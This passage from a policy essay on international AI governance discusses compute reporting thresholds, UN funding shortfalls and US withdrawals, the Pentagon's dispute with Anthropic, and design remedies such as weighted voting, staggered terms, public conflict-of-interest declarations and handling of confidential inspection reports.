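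A technical definition can determine which companies have to report. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to make a model, and 30% of that goes to generating artificial training data. If the standard doesn't count that part, the company's total is 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below a reporting threshold of 10^26. The same definition could also leave the artificial text out of the company's data records.

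### What happens when a funder leaves

The UN has had too little money for its existing work, let alone for inspectors. At the end of 2025, members owed a record $1.57 billion to its regular budget, with the United States owing most of it. In January, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse".

An accounting rule made the shortage worse. Suppose members approve a budget of $100 but pay only $80, and the UN spends $75. Under the old rule, the UN had to credit members with the unspent $25, although it had only $5 left. On 30 June 2026, members agreed, on a trial basis, that the UN should return only money it has received. This change will help, but it does not make members pay what they owe.

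On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them parts of the UN. None of them inspects training data or chips, but several deal with data in other ways. They include UNCTAD, which serves the commission whose working group is writing the report on data governance, and the UN's economic and social department, which runs the UN's statistics division. The order also covered the United Nations University, which supplies the Scientific Panel's drafting staff. Also on the list were the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, the two scientific bodies people most often compare with the Panel.

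The ITU was not on the list. Two days later, Kristinova (2026) observed in *Redefining Leadership* that the United States was still firmly engaged with international organisations on telecommunications, energy and scientific research, and had considerable influence in institutions it criticised. A government can therefore stop paying for the UN's work on who benefits from data and still keep its seat where engineers write technical standards.

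After the United States, a large funder of the World Health Organization, announced in January 2025 that it would leave, the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion. A similar cut would force an AI inspectorate to choose which countries to stop visiting.

A member's departure also gives the remaining payers more influence. The United States is due to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. If the other members covered the American share in proportion to their own, each bill would rise by 28% and China would pay about 26% of the total, although the UN's present rules cap any one member's share at 22%. American politicians who already suspect the UN of favouring China would have a stronger case after the United States left.

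### When the overseer is also a customer

National overseers can also have a stake in the outcome. The Pentagon buys AI, and it had a dispute with one supplier, Anthropic, when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

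Courts have disagreed about whether that was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

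A government, like any customer, may drop a supplier whose conditions it dislikes. When it acts as a regulator, it needs a reason that would apply equally to a supplier that had accepted all its terms. A government that has just lost an argument over a contract will find it difficult to show that it had such a reason. The dispute with the Pentagon concerned how the military uses finished models, so it is only indirect evidence about the oversight of training. Still, if the same government had to approve training runs, a developer might expect easier treatment after accepting the Pentagon's terms.

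All three proposals in Congress would put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which has also used its discretion against Anthropic. In June 2026 the department issued an export-control directive that forced the company to disable two models worldwide, and the government reversed it after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues call such interventions reckless because they followed no statutory process. The US government has a financial interest in compute too, because it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

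American companies can sue their government, and Anthropic won one of its two cases against it. Suing the UN is much harder. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, thousands of people died, but American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN has legal immunity. If a careless international inspector exposed a developer's trade secrets, the developer might have no court to go to. To avoid this, either a treaty would have to create a tribunal for such claims or national regulators would have to do the inspecting.

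### Remedies and their record

Voting rules can keep rich and poor members from overruling each other. The Global Environment Facility, for example, funds environmental projects in poorer countries. When its council holds a formal vote, a proposal needs the support of 60% of the member countries and of donors who provide 60% of the money. In practice the council decides by consensus, which members have more reason to seek when neither side can win a vote alone.

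The effect on AI would depend on whether votes were weighted by compute, population or something else. If a proposal needed the support of countries with 60% of the world's compute, the United States could block any proposal, because all other countries together have 25% of the known total. Votes on training data could be weighted by population instead, which would give no country a veto because none has more than a fifth of the world's people.

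Members are legally obliged to pay assessed dues, so a body funded by dues depends less on donors' favour than one funded by voluntary gifts, as the Scientific Panel is. However, the UN has little power to collect dues. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. The American share of the $3.45 billion budget for 2026 is about $760 million. At that rate, the United States could withhold roughly $1.5 billion before it lost its vote, and the UN would be in crisis long before then.

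Fixed terms protect experts from dismissal, but they also give governments a regular chance to block appointments. Judges on the appeals body of the World Trade Organization served four-year terms, renewable once. The United States blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016 and later blocked all new appointments, which left the body with too few judges to hear a case by December 2019. All 40 members of the Scientific Panel finish their terms on 11 February 2029, so a dispute over the next list could leave the panel empty. Staggered terms would help, as would a rule that members stay until someone replaces them.

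Rules on conflicts of interest work better when outsiders can see the declarations. In 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that experts who helped write the WHO's guidance on flu pandemics had taken money from makers of flu drugs, and that the WHO had not disclosed these ties. An independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy, which had made the suspicion hard to dispel. The European Medicines Agency now puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

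The European Commission (2025) went further, saying that the scientists who help it enforce the AI Act should be independent of every AI provider and that their declarations should be public. Under that rule, the four company employees could not sit on the UN's Panel. The stricter rule suits a group that supports enforcement, but a panel that only summarises research can probably include people who work for the companies. It is too early to tell whether the European experts will know enough about frontier models without company employees among them.

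Basing the body in a smaller country would solve some practical problems. The United States can refuse visas to people who need to visit the UN in New York, as it did to the Palestinian president in September 2025, so a Chinese inspector would be better off with an office in Geneva. But a base outside the United States gives only limited protection from American pressure. The International Criminal Court is in The Hague, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its prosecutor and several of its judges, which cut some of them off from credit cards and American online services. The Netherlands would also be an awkward host for a body that inspects chips, because one of its largest companies, ASML, makes the machines used to produce them.

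The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared possible hosts for an international scientific report on AI. It found that the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was less affected by geopolitics but had weaker funding.

Publishing findings in full lets outsiders see what a government or company has removed. After the Berlin meeting, anyone could compare the IPCC's summary with the full report. Governments could also comment on the findings without editing them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a council separate from the expert committee review each annual report and add footnotes. Publishing the methods matters as much as publishing the findings. The British government published the principles and procedures for the other report that Bengio chairs, in *International Scientific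 Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), before the first edition came out.

An inspectorate could publish the number of chips at a site and whether a training run had passed the threshold. It would have to keep some information confidential, because its files might show how a developer selects and mixes its training data, or list dangerous biology papers. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reports on Iran formally go only to its Board and other member states, yet newspapers often quote them the same day. An AI body should assume that its confidential reports will leak too, and include as few secrets as possible.

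### A new Secretary-General

Guterres's successor will appoint the official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat and, if he or she serves a normal five-year term, will propose the Panel's next 40 members in 2029. The United States and China can each veto a candidate for Secretary-General in the Security Council, so both will have had to accept the person who proposes those members.

Several of Guterres's projects will also need a new sponsor. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists four that he announced in July: a fund for AI, a network for building skills, a pledge on child safety and an initiative on environmental transparency. The environmental initiative could help an overseer of compute if it persuades companies to report how much electricity their data centres use.

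A Secretary-General cannot create inspectors or change the Panel's terms unless states agree. But the next Secretary-General could publish, without a vote, how much each donor gave the Panel and on what conditions.
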